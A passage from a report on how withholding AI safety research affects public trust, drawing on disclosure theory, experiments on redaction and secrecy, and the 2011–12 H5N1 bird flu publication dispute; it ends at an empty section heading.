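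If the theory of unravelling is right, senders should reveal every number except perhaps 1, and receivers should treat a blank report as a 1. The senders revealed favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers' guesses and stated beliefs showed that they were not suspicious enough of blank reports.

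Suppose senders hide every 1 and 2 and reveal the rest, so the average number behind a blank report is 1.5. A receiver who ignores the sender's motive would mistakenly guess 3, the average of all five numbers, and a sender with a 1 or a 2 would gain by staying silent. Unravelling would stop because receivers' guesses were too high to make these senders reveal their numbers.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion when receivers did not get repeated feedback. The public rarely gets such feedback on AI safety, because it seldom learns what the withheld results were. Specialists who regularly see both the published claims and the later facts may become more suspicious. If so, withholding results would damage a developer's standing with scientists and partner governments sooner than with the public.

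The game was simpler than the real situation. Receivers always knew that the sender had a number, senders could not give a security reason for silence, and the sender was not a company or agency that people already trusted or distrusted. The experiment is good evidence that people can underestimate what silence means, but it does not measure how much they trust AI institutions. It does suggest that trust may hold until someone exposes a secret that people hadn't noticed, and then fall.

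### Announced and hidden restriction

In an announced restriction, the holder of a result tells the public that the result exists and that it is withholding some or all of it. In a hidden restriction, the public does not learn that the result exists. Milgrom assumed that buyers could detect concealment and could even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An announcement brings outsiders closer to the position of those buyers, because they at least know that something is missing.

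In the worked example, outsiders think there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer has tested its model for a certain fault, and a 30 per cent chance that the model has the fault. If they hear nothing, their estimate of the chance of a fault rises only to about 31 per cent, because the most likely explanation is that no test took place. If they then learn that the developer ran the test and withheld the result, their estimate rises to 63 per cent. It would have reached 63 per cent immediately if the developer had announced at the start that it was withholding the result.

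A hidden restriction should do little damage to trust until someone exposes it. It should then do more damage than an announcement would have, because outsiders also learn that the developer hides things and may start to suspect that it is hiding more. An experiment could test this by telling one group about a restriction from the start and letting another group discover the same restriction later through a news report. If both groups ended up equally distrustful, the prediction would be wrong.

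A developer or agency that does not expect to be found out has a reason to hide its restrictions, because hiding them avoids immediate suspicion. NIST's unpublished 2024 exercise, for example, could not have raised suspicion among people who had never heard of it. Low public concern about withheld research is therefore weak evidence that withholding is harmless.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured something close to hidden restriction in AI developers' safety frameworks, the public documents in which companies promise to test their models for dangerous capabilities and say what they will do if they find them. Zhu compared successive versions with the companies' own accounts of what had changed. The eight revisions that came with such an account contained 392 material changes. The accounts did not identify 64 per cent of these changes under a strict standard, which required showing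 both what had changed and in which direction, or 30 per cent under a looser standard, which also accepted a mention of the general type of commitment.

Under the strict standard, the accounts missed 70 per cent of the changes that weakened or removed a commitment, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write these accounts may just want to describe what is new. The measurements also depend on difficult judgements about what counts as an announcement. AI models helped with the coding and did the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes.

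Leaving aside entirely new commitments, about 78 per cent of the changes in these eight revisions weakened a commitment, compared with about 82 per cent of the changes that the accounts missed. Someone who discovers that a change was unannounced should therefore be only slightly more inclined to think that it weakened a commitment. The public may still react much more strongly, because people often resent concealment regardless of what was hidden. The disclosure models omit this reaction because, in them, buyers and investors care only about what the hidden information probably was.

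### When silence is normal

Silence is a bad sign when outsiders expect developers to publish reassuring results, but it can be slightly reassuring when developers usually publish only warnings. Ding models a developer that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the people who could defend against it. A warning may also lead a rival to conclude that the developer is ahead and work faster. In the model, more advanced developers have more to lose if a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

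In Ding's numerical illustration, one project in five has found a danger. Among developers with such a finding, only 18 per cent of the advanced ones issue a warning, compared with 28 per cent of the others. On these figures, an outsider who hears no warning from a project should lower their estimate of the chance that it has found a danger from 20 per cent to about 16 per cent. The absence of a warning is therefore poor evidence of safety, although a public that expects to hear about every danger might find it very reassuring.

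Ding then adds a confidential channel for telling defenders. A confidential report reduces the risk of an accident by a third less than a public warning does, but the rival cannot see it. With this channel, developers report about 32 per cent of their dangerous findings, either publicly or confidentially, up from 21 per cent. Public warnings also increase, from 21 to about 24 per cent of findings, because the rival speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings, down from 61 per cent. The numbers are invented to show how the mechanism works, so they cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect in practice, but they do show that private reporting need not reduce what the public learns.

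### What a reviewer would have to do

In the worked example, the reviewer removes suspicion only if they see every result and decide on hazard alone, and outsiders believe this. A reviewer who sees only the results the developer selects cannot correct the selection. An experiment could describe the same restriction to several groups and change only the reviewer's powers. Review should protect trust most when the reviewer has full access and may publish a disagreement, and hardly at all when the developer can block the verdict. If people were equally reassured whatever the reviewer's powers, they would be responding to the mere mention of a reviewer, and weak review could gain trust it had not earned.

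Charnock and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the developer has a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep editorial control. Under the exit clause mentioned earlier, the public at least learns that a review took place, so the restriction is announced. Developers may be more willing to take part on these terms, but outsiders cannot judge whether the developer fixed any problems.

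Ding suggests that developers should also have to keep confidential logs of their evaluations, held by an oversight body or a third-party evaluator. The overseer could calculate how often a developer withholds good results and how often it withholds bad ones, then publish those two rates without the results themselves. This would give outsiders the information they need for the calculation above. It would work best with many results, since the rates for a developer with only three or four could reveal what a particular test found.

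Grossman's paper contains another possible substitute for disclosure, the warranty. A car seller can offer one against breakdowns when buyers cannot judge how well the car is built but can easily see whether it breaks down. A developer that cannot publish its evidence could similarly accept liability for specified harms. Outsiders would then have reason to be suspicious of a developer that claimed its model was safe but refused to accept liability. However, a warranty is worth little against a disaster too large for the company to pay for.

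### Releasing only the reassuring results

Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and buyers assume the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. If a developer ran ten tests and published three, a careful reader would assume none of the other seven went better than the worst of the three.

Readers can make this correction only if they know there were ten tests. If they think there were three, they will take the published results as the full picture. Telling readers how many tests were run should therefore reduce their trust in a developer that published only a few good results and increase their trust in one that published nearly everything.

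Publishing some bad results should also make outsiders less suspicious of the results a developer still withholds. In the worked example, if developers withheld 40 per cent of their bad results instead of 80 per cent, and still withheld 20 per cent of the good ones, the chance that a withheld result was bad would fall from 63 to 46 per cent. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same list of withheld studies and showing only one group some unfavourable results that the developer had chosen to publish.

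## What do surveys and experiments show about secrecy and public trust?

In experiments, people tend to react badly to secrecy, but most effects are small or moderate, and in a few cases secrecy made people more confident. These experiments were about a plane crash, treaties, military operations and vaccines, not AI. How far they apply to AI safety research depends on what the researchers showed and asked the participants.

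### What a trust question measures

In *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency on Trust*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013) divided trust in a government organisation into three beliefs: that it is competent, cares about citizens and is honest. Secrecy could affect these beliefs differently. Someone who sees a redacted AI test report might still think the agency is good at testing but doubt that it is telling the whole truth. Researchers who asked only one question about "trust" would miss this difference.

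Short experiments mostly measure temporary reactions. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* distinguishes a person's lasting disposition to trust scientists from their trust in a particular situation, and notes that a brief experiment probably changes only the second. The paper also found no evidence that trust in science affects what people intend to do about their health.

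A change in trust may therefore not change behaviour. A voter who distrusts an AI testing agency could still want to double its budget because they are afraid of AI, and another could trust the agency but prefer to spend the money on hospitals. Legislators or ministers make the decisions about budgets and treaties, and they have to weigh competing claims that a poll respondent can ignore.

Another weakness of polls about openness is that almost everyone thinks openness sounds good. *Signaling the trustworthiness of science* reports a 2019 telephone survey of 1,253 US adults. When asked what matters in judging a scientific claim, 68 per cent said it was important that researchers share their data and are fully open about their methods, compared with 55 per cent for publication in a peer-reviewed journal. However, the response rate was 7 per cent, and people who say openness matters to them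 may not notice when it is missing.

*The societal impact of Open Science* summarises a German survey and experiment by Rosman and colleagues on whether openness increases trust in scientists. In the survey, most people said that open-science practices, such as making papers free to read, were important and increased their trust. In the experiment, people read descriptions of research that either did or did not mention such practices, and the effects on trust were inconclusive. Song and colleagues found a clearer effect in the United States, where members of the public rated open research and the people who did it as more credible and trustworthy. Openness therefore probably increases trust somewhat, but less than people say it does.

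The same caution applies to polls about AI. If a large majority favoured publishing the results of safety tests, that would show what people want, but not how much trust an agency loses when it withholds the results.

A poll can also make people look more hostile to secrecy than they are. Myrick's *Why So Secretive?* cites a 2012 survey of 1,000 US adults in which more respondents supported military action than covert action to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. Respondents may have disliked the secrecy, but they may also have expected covert action to fail or to involve unsavoury methods. An experiment can separate these explanations by changing only whether the action is secret.

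### Black boxes in a crash report

The experiments closest to the case of a redacted AI safety report concern TWA Flight 800, which exploded near New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had ignited. According to a popular conspiracy theory, the US Navy shot the plane down by accident and the government covered it up.

In *Classified or Coverup?* (2021), Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues gave participants a short, balanced account of the official explanation for the crash and the conspiracy theory. Some participants then read three government documents supporting the official explanation. Others read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space to make it look as if the government had removed passages. A comparison group read old recipes instead. Everyone then rated five statements about the crash and the investigation.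 The researchers combined each person's ratings into a score from 1 to 6, with higher scores for stronger belief in the conspiracy theory.

Researchers ran the experiment in 2014 with 2,524 paid online participants and again in 2015 with 2,515 others. In 2015, they told participants who saw the black boxes that the government had removed text to protect aviation safety and national security.

| What participants read | Average score, 2014 | Leaned towards the conspiracy theory, 2014 | Average score, 2015 | Leaned towards the conspiracy theory, 2015 |
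|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 2.60 | 26% | 2.64 | 29% |
| Complete documents | 2.32 | 18% | 2.35 | 20% |
| Documents with black boxes | 2.52 | 24% | 2.50 | 24% |

The complete documents made people less inclined to believe the conspiracy theory. The black boxes cancelled about 70 per cent of this benefit in 2014 and about half of it in 2015. In 2014 they raised the average score by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect but enough to move 6 people in every 100 across the midpoint of the scale.

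The redaction boxes raised suspicion more than they lowered confidence in the investigation. In 2014, they raised belief that the government was covering up the true cause by 0.27 points. They lowered belief that it had investigated thoroughly and found the true cause by only 0.13 points that year and 0.10 points in 2015. Neither decrease was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. If people react to AI reports in the same way, redactions would damage an agency's reputation for honesty more than for competence.

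Even with the black boxes, people who saw the documents were about as likely to believe the conspiracy theory in 2014 as people who read recipes instead, and less likely in 2015. This is some evidence for publishing a redacted AI report rather than nothing. But nobody told the recipe readers that the government was withholding a document. People who know that an agency is refusing to release a report might be more suspicious than the recipe readers were.

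The effect could be larger or smaller for AI. It could be smaller because participants had just read a conspiracy theory that blamed the government for the Flight 800 crash, and the redactions fitted that story. An AI testing agency, by contrast, usually reports on somebody else's product. But Nyhan and colleagues expected real redactions, which remove text that readers would otherwise see, to have a stronger effect than their fake ones, and news stories about redactions to have an even stronger effect. Most people would learn about a withheld AI report from the news.

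### Does it help to give a reason?

After adjusting for rounding, the effect of the black boxes was 0.19 points in 2014, when participants did not read a security reason, and 0.14 points in 2015, when they did. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.06, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.085, which is larger than the difference itself. The experiments were also more than a year apart and had different participants. They show that a security reason does not remove suspicion, but not whether it reduces suspicion.

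A better test randomly assigns different reasons for secrecy within one experiment. Myrick (2023), in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, did this by telling US adults why a government had negotiated an agreement in secret. People generally disliked the secrecy, but they found it more acceptable when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

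These reasons resemble two of the motives for withholding AI safety research, preventing misuse and avoiding embarrassment. The experiment suggests that the public would more readily tolerate withholding research to prevent misuse. It did not test commercial confidentiality, the reason Anthropic gave for most of the redactions that METR reviewed in March 2026. Participants could also take the stated motive as fact because the researcher had supplied it, whereas people who read a company's or an agency's own explanation have to decide whether to believe it.

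Secrecy also lowers public support more when it serves no purpose. In three earlier experiments, in November 2018, Myrick asked 3,000 US adults about imaginary American operations abroad. In one scenario, the government helped rebels fight a repressive dictator and either informed the American public or kept the operation completely secret. Participants rated their approval from 1 to 7. Secrecy lowered approval by about 0.6 points in the first two experiments. In the third, participants read that military experts had agreed secrecy would not affect the outcome, and it lowered approval by 0.9 points. These figures come from separate groups of 1,000 people, but all three groups came from the same survey marketplace in the same month.

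An AI agency might therefore lose more trust by withholding a finding that attackers already know than by withholding one that would give them real help. The public would first have to learn that the secrecy was pointless, usually from outside experts.

### How much does the outcome matter?

Myrick also told participants how each operation had ended and asked them to rate it again. In these second ratings, the outcome affected approval much more than secrecy did. Success raised approval by about 1.2 points compared with failure, while secrecy lowered it by 0.2 to 0.3 points, or by 0.5 when secrecy had no advantage.

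This could be because people gave extra weight to the last thing they read. Myrick checked by repeating the first experiment with another 1,000 adults, who read everything before giving a single rating. The effect of secrecy was even smaller.

The estimate from before people knew the outcome may be more relevant to AI safety research, because when safety work succeeds, often nothing happens, and the public has no clear success to weigh against the secrecy. A visible failure is easier to imagine, such as a cyberattack that used a weakness an agency had known about. In Myrick's first experiment, people rated a secret failure about 1.4 points lower than a public success, roughly the sum of the separate penalties for secrecy and failure. But the secrecy in that experiment had not caused the failure, and people might react much more strongly if publication could have prevented the attack.

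Secrecy had a larger negative effect in a German experiment, but the experiment measured support for international agreements. In *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, Juhl and Hilpert (2019) surveyed 2,575 people in July 2017 from a panel designed to represent the German population. Participants read about an imaginary trade or environmental agreement between the European Union and Australia. Some read that the negotiators had published every proposal online immediately. Others read that the public had no access during the talks and that the results went online afterwards. A third group was told nothing about how open the talks were. Everyone rated the agreement on a six-point scale from "very bad" to "very good".

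The agreement was the same in every version, but people were on average about 16 percentage points less likely to rate it favourably if the talks had been secret (95 per cent interval: 12 to 20 points). The public eventually saw the results, so the secrecy was only a delay, the mildest form of restriction. However, participants read no justification for the delay, whereas a researcher who delays publishing a flaw until engineers have fixed it can give a good one.

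The effect also depended on the subject of the agreement. Compared with saying nothing about openness, mentioning secrecy reduced favourable ratings by about 9 points for the trade agreement and 20 points for the environmental one. Mentioning openness raised them by about 11 points for trade and had no detectable effect for the environment. Juhl and Hilpert point out that 76 per cent already rated the environmental agreement favourably, so openness had less room to raise its rating. Another possible explanation is that people already assume trade talks are secret. If so, the effect of announcing that AI research had been withheld would depend on how much secrecy people already expected from AI companies and governments.

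Juhl and Hilpert argued that openness reassures ordinary citizens, who are unlikely to read thousands of pages of negotiating documents, because journalists and elected representatives can look for problems on their behalf. Their experiment did not test this explanation directly, but it is plausible for AI too. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* similarly notes that the public usually has to accept or reject a scientific claim without seeing the data or code behind it. Publishing only a summary could still lower public trust if it prevents experts from checking the result, even if the summary contains as much as citizens would ever have read.

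### When secrecy makes people more confident

Under some conditions, people treat secrecy as a sign of quality. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on US foreign policy. In one, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to secret information than to public information. The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* describes another, which used two real policy papers from 1995 about American intervention to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. People judged the same information to be more accurate and reliable when it was labeled secret. They also thought national security decisions were wiser when officials had based them on secret information.

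An official who says that classified tests show a model to be dangerous might therefore persuade more people than one who cites a public study, even though secrecy would not make the conclusion any more reliable. The public might also more readily accept a false reassurance that seemed to come from secret evidence.

These results conflict less with those of Nyhan and colleagues than they seem to. In the experiment with the policy papers, participants could read the supposedly secret material, which may have made them feel they had privileged access. The black boxes reminded people that they lacked such access. Most withheld AI research is closer to the black boxes, because the public never reads it. The label may help more when officials reveal part of a secret.

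*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) examines this kind of partial disclosure, in which unnamed officials reveal selected foreign policy secrets. It uses two survey experiments to argue that such disclosures can increase support for military force because people infer that the policy will succeed. An AI agency could similarly gain support by letting unnamed officials describe reassuring tests. The unravelling theory predicts that a careful outsider would ask why the agency had not released the rest, but the public may not ask.

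### When openness doesn't help

In experiments on government transparency, openness often does not raise trust, although it might be expected to if secrecy lowers trust. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues studied 381 students in the Netherlands and 279 in South Korea. The Dutch students visited web pages about a local government's air pollution policy, and the Korean students visited pages about their national government's identity theft policy. The researchers varied the information in three separate experiments, one on how officials had made a decision, one on what the policy contained and one on what it had achieved. Comparison groups saw no web page.

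Information about how officials had made the decision had no significant effect in the Netherlands. In South Korea, it lowered students' rating of the government's competence by 0.93 points on a five-point scale, while their ratings of its honesty and concern for citizens did not change. A balanced account of the policy's good and bad sides lowered the competence rating by 0.4 points in South Korea and had no significant effect in the Netherlands.

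The researchers had predicted a more negative reaction in South Korea because people there are more accepting of hierarchy and think longer term. The results fit that prediction but are weak evidence for it, because the two groups read about different problems and different levels of government. They are better evidence that openness can lower trust by showing people how an institution works. An AI agency that published complete records of its testing might reveal small budgets, rushed deadlines and disagreements between experts. Trust could then fall to a level that might better match how reliable the agency is.

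People also seem to gain little reassurance from knowing that they could obtain information. In two survey experiments reported in *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin told participants about rights under US freedom of information law. This either had no effect on participants' trust in government agencies or slightly reduced it. A legal right to request AI test results might still be useful to journalists and researchers, but its existence alone may not increase public trust.

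Announcing a reform can backfire too. *No harm in being self-corrective* describes earlier studies in which people learned about plans to make psychology more open, for example by sharing data. Learning about the plans had no effect on trust in the field in one study and lowered it in another. One suggested explanation is that people were surprised that researchers did not already work this way. An AI company that announces it will start publishing its safety tests could get the same reaction from customers who had assumed it already did.

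Together, these studies suggest that secrecy and openness affect trust to different degrees. People may regard openness as normal and give little credit for it, but notice when someone departs from it. If so, an agency could lose trust by withdrawing reports it used to publish, and regain only some of it by publishing them again. None of the experiments tested this sequence.

### Publishing bad news

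Vaccine researchers have tested what happens when an authority discloses facts that count against its own advice. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) found that openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but increased trust. The evidence is unusually strong for this field. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* reports that more than 13,000 people, half of them Danish and half American, took part in the experiments, whose plans the researchers had registered in advance.

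A British trial in April 2021 had a compatible result, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports. Some adults read a message designed to persuade them to take a COVID-19 vaccine, and others read a balanced account of its benefits, risks and uncertainties. Readers found the balanced account no less trustworthy, and those with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. An AI agency might therefore reach sceptics better by frankly explaining what its tests could not establish than by reassuring them.

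*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 per cent said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61 per cent of this group, or roughly a fifth of everyone surveyed, felt that key information was missing. But people are not always good judges of what changed their minds, and someone who already distrusted vaccines might blame the authorities afterwards.

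Disclosing how a model helped with a cyberattack might help someone carry out another, a risk that does not arise when disclosing a vaccine's side effects. The vaccine studies therefore support publishing unfavourable conclusions about AI models more than they support publishing the methods behind them.

The results also suggest that companies and public agencies have different incentives to disclose. If people react to AI as they did to vaccines, publishing a serious weakness in a model would make them less willing to use it but more willing to believe whoever disclosed it. A company that depends on sales might therefore choose not to publish. A public agency has more reason to disclose the weakness, because it sells nothing and needs people to believe its next warning.

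### The leaked climate emails

In November 2009, someone released emails between climate scientists in Britain and the United States without permission. Critics called the affair "Climategate" and said the emails showed that scientists had hidden or manipulated evidence. Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists* recounts that several investigations found no support for these claims. The case is useful because people encountered the apparent concealment in the news rather than in a questionnaire.

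*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) reported that nationally representative US surveys from 2008 and 2010 showed significant falls in belief in climate change, concern about its risks and trust in scientists. An earlier working paper with the same title found that trust in scientists fell mainly among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source of information about global warming.

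The leak can explain at most part of these changes. The second survey took place in December 2009 and January 2010, more than a year after the first. A deep recession came in between, and news of errors in a major United Nations climate report came out soon after the emails. In June 2010, only about a third of Americans remembered hearing or reading about the affair, and 71 per cent of those could not recall any details, which leaves about one American in ten who could. People may remember the impression a story made after forgetting its details, but such a low figure makes it harder to attribute a national change in opinion to the emails.

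Who loses trust may matter more for AI policy than how much trust falls on average. If exposure of a withheld AI study lowered trust equally across the population, every party would have a mild reason to demand more openness. If it lowered trust mainly among one party's voters, that party might cut the testing agency's budget when it came to power, even if average trust in polls had barely changed. But climate change was already a partisan issue in the United States in 2009, so the same pattern may not appear for AI. Nyhan and colleagues did not find that redactions had a stronger effect on people already inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

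### An experiment on AI safety findings

An experiment on AI could combine the design of the black boxes with Myrick's random assignment of reasons. Participants would read a short report by a government agency on whether a new AI model can help with cyberattacks. The visible text would be the same in every group that sees the report, so any difference between those groups would come from the restriction rather than the evidence.

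| Group | What participants see or learn | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The complete report | Comparison for the other groups |
| 2 | The report with black boxes and no reason | Effect of visible redaction |
| 3 | As group 2, but the agency says the missing text would help attackers | Effect of a security reason |
| 4 | As group 2, but the agency says the missing text contains trade secrets | Effect of a commercial reason |
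| 5 | As group 3, but an outside evaluator who read everything confirms the reason | Value of independent review |
| 6 | As group 3, but a news story says officials wanted to avoid criticism | Effect of a disputed reason |
| 7 | Only that the report exists and the agency will not release it | Effect of withholding everything |

Half of each group would read that the model gave attackers little help, and the other half that it gave them a lot. Group 7 would learn the same conclusion in one sentence. This design would show whether people are more suspicious of a restriction when the finding is reassuring, and whether secrecy makes a warning more persuasive, as the secrecy heuristic would suggest.

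The questions should ask separately about the agency's competence, honesty and concern for the public. They should also ask about decisions, such as whether Congress should increase the agency's budget if the money had to come from another programme, and whether the country should keep sharing test results with its allies. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether the effect lasts. Some participants could then read about a cyberattack, to test whether people are less forgiving of secrecy after a failure.

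The experiment would have to be large. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n ≈ 15.7 / d².

Detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, the size of the black boxes' effect in 2014, would require about 700 people per group. The difference between a good reason and no reason is probably smaller than the effect of redaction. If it were half the size of that effect, each group would need about 2,800 people, or nearly 20,000 for all seven. A smaller study could find no difference between the reasons even if they matter.

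The researchers could also check whether people distrust secrecy for good reason. They could give participants the withholding rates from the earlier worked example and ask how likely a withheld result is to be bad. The correct answer is 63 per cent if developers tend to hide bad results, but 30 per cent if a reviewer withholds good and bad results equally often. Participants who gave the same estimate in both cases would be reacting to secrecy itself. If participants' estimates were close to the correct figures, a fall in trust would be a reasonable response to the agency's conduct, and explaining its reasons better would not be enough to reverse it.

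## What did secrecy do to trust and cooperation in biology and nuclear physics?

Experiments can show how people react in the minutes after reading about a secret. Partnerships between governments or laboratories last for years, so the evidence about them has to come from history. Flu researchers, atomic scientists and the founders of CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, made very different choices about how much to share.

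### The bird flu papers

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. That year, two research teams announced that they had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu scientists often use as stand-ins for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both teams, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin. Until then, nobody had known whether H5N1 could spread easily among mammals. The experiments showed that it could, but they also suggested how someone might make a virus capable of starting a pandemic.

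Fouchier announced his result at a conference before any journal had published it. Murdock and Koepsell (2014), in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, recount that he called it "very bad news" and that the press seized on his remark that this was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". So what Bostrom calls the idea hazard was already public, and only the methods and the list of mutations were still secret.

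In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the main conclusions but leave out those details. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints an official statement in which the board's members wrote that their recommendation was unanimous, that it was the first of its kind in the life sciences, and that physicists had faced a similar situation in the 1940s.

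*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) points out that the board had no legal power over the journals. The editors were willing to leave out the details if the government found a way to send them to scientists who needed them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

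The plan was to redact the research and share the details only with selected readers, and the choice of readers caused much of the trouble. A laboratory that knew the mutations could look for them in samples from sick birds, which would be most useful in countries where H5N1 was common. The blog post *We Will Speak for You* called the redaction "scientific imperialism". It objected that American officials were deciding who could read the research, even though the virus was endemic in Indonesia, Vietnam and several other countries but not in the United States, and at least half of the research had been done outside the United States.

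### Indonesia and the flu samples

This complaint dated back to at least late 2006, when Indonesia stopped sending its H5N1 flu samples to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO). For about 50 years, countries had sent the network flu samples free of charge, and it had made them available to vaccine companies. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, explains that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had supplied. The WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared samples without the consent of the countries that sent them. Indonesia argued that poor countries were giving away viruses and getting back vaccines they could not afford.

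According to TIME's *A New Flu Fight*, 63 people had died of bird flu in Indonesia, more than in any other country. Without its samples, the WHO would have had trouble tracking the virus or choosing the right strain for a vaccine. David Heymann, a WHO official, told the magazine there was "a danger cooperation could collapse", though he conceded that the Indonesians had a point.

Indonesia claimed sovereign rights over viruses found on its territory. The United States replied that every country had a duty to share samples "without preconditions". Fidler thought Indonesia's legal position was plausible, because no treaty in force at the time clearly required it to share. He found its appeal to the Convention on Biological Diversity less persuasive, because that treaty protects organisms that countries want to conserve, and everyone wanted to eradicate H5N1. In March 2007 the United States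 and Japan offered six countries, including Indonesia, $18 million towards making and stockpiling vaccines, but this did not end the dispute. Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*.

In May 2011, after four more years of difficult talks, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share virus samples in return for a share of the benefits of studying them. According to *Navigating the policy landscape*, a review of such arrangements, organisations outside the WHO's laboratory network must sign a binding agreement with the WHO to get samples, and these agreements are the main source of the benefits. Peter Horby, a specialist in infectious diseases interviewed in *One world, one health*, thought Indonesia's refusal had done some good because it forced people to think about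 fair sharing.

Indonesia stopped sharing viruses because it thought others were profiting from its contribution, not because anyone had kept research secret from it. The episode is good evidence that a country that feels cheated may stop sharing, but only indirect evidence about secrecy. Secrecy could cause the same resentment if a country supplied viruses and then could not read what scientists had learned from them.

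By December 2011, it was reasonable to fear that redacting the two ferret papers would lead countries to stop sharing virus samples. The WHO's sharing framework was seven months old, and the experiments had used viruses from its earlier sharing network. The WHO warned that the research "must not undermine this major public health achievement", but its statement was about whether the scientists would work with and credit colleagues in the countries where the viruses came from. It did not mention redaction. In *Risky Research and Human Health*, a note for the American Society of International Law, Fidler observed that the framework had not otherwise come up in the controversy. None of these accounts describes a government threatening to stop sharing because of the redaction.

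### From redaction to publication

On 16 and 17 February 2012, the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read both the full and the redacted papers under tight security. The group concluded that redaction would not work because nobody had a system for deciding who could see the missing details, and the details would probably leak once they were sent to laboratories in many countries. The experiments had also used standard methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out much of what was missing. The group preferred to publish everything after a delay, during which officials would explain the research to the public and review the safety of the laboratories.

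The WHO held the meeting in private and chose most of the participants because they had a role in the research, in supplying the viruses or in carrying out a solution, so it was not a fair sample of opinion. CIDRAP News' *Biosecurity panel chief voices mixed reaction to WHO meeting* (2012) reports that two participants opposed full publication, Paul Keim, the NSABB's chair, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute was part of the NIH. Keim said flu scientists were only part of the global community that needed a say. Laurie Garrett, a global health specialist, thought even the word "consensus" was doubtful.

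At the end of March, the NSABB considered revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives several reasons. The authors' clarifications had persuaded the majority that the altered viruses were not both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not enable misuse in the near future. New evidence suggested that knowing the mutations might help surveillance. The majority also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information, and that this "could undermine valuable international collaborations".

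The six dissenters agreed that global cooperation was important but thought Fouchier's paper could still help someone make a dangerous virus. They also doubted that health agencies could use the mutation data soon, because existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) later gave this doubt some support, arguing in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain-of-function research?* that the expected benefits of such experiments had yet to appear. If they were right, redaction would have harmed other countries less than its critics claimed.

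The board also considered practical problems. Ken Berns, a member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international way to pass on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". Since the board weighed all these points together, nobody can say how much the fear of losing partners contributed to the result. Nobody found out whether the fear was justified either, because the journals never published the redacted versions. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012. *Science* published Fouchier's later that year, after the Dutch government delayed it further by requiring an export licence for the manuscript.

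The clearest damage was to Fouchier's relationship with his funder. Murdock and Koepsell quote him as saying that he "would not be silenced by the Americans anymore" and note that he continued his work with European Union money. They also suggest that the public may have lost confidence in the institutions involved, but they cite no survey. The affair showed that the United States had no general policy for such research and led to a series of rules on dual-use biology.

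In *A science that knows no country*, Hurlbut examines both H5N1 disputes and questions whether openness is as neutral as it sounds. He argues that scientists who demand a free global flow of viruses and data are claiming a kind of sovereignty for themselves, particularly when they dismiss national governments' claims. The system Indonesia objected to was already very open, and Indonesia objected because scientists could get its viruses freely but Indonesians could not get the vaccines.

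### Physicists stop publishing

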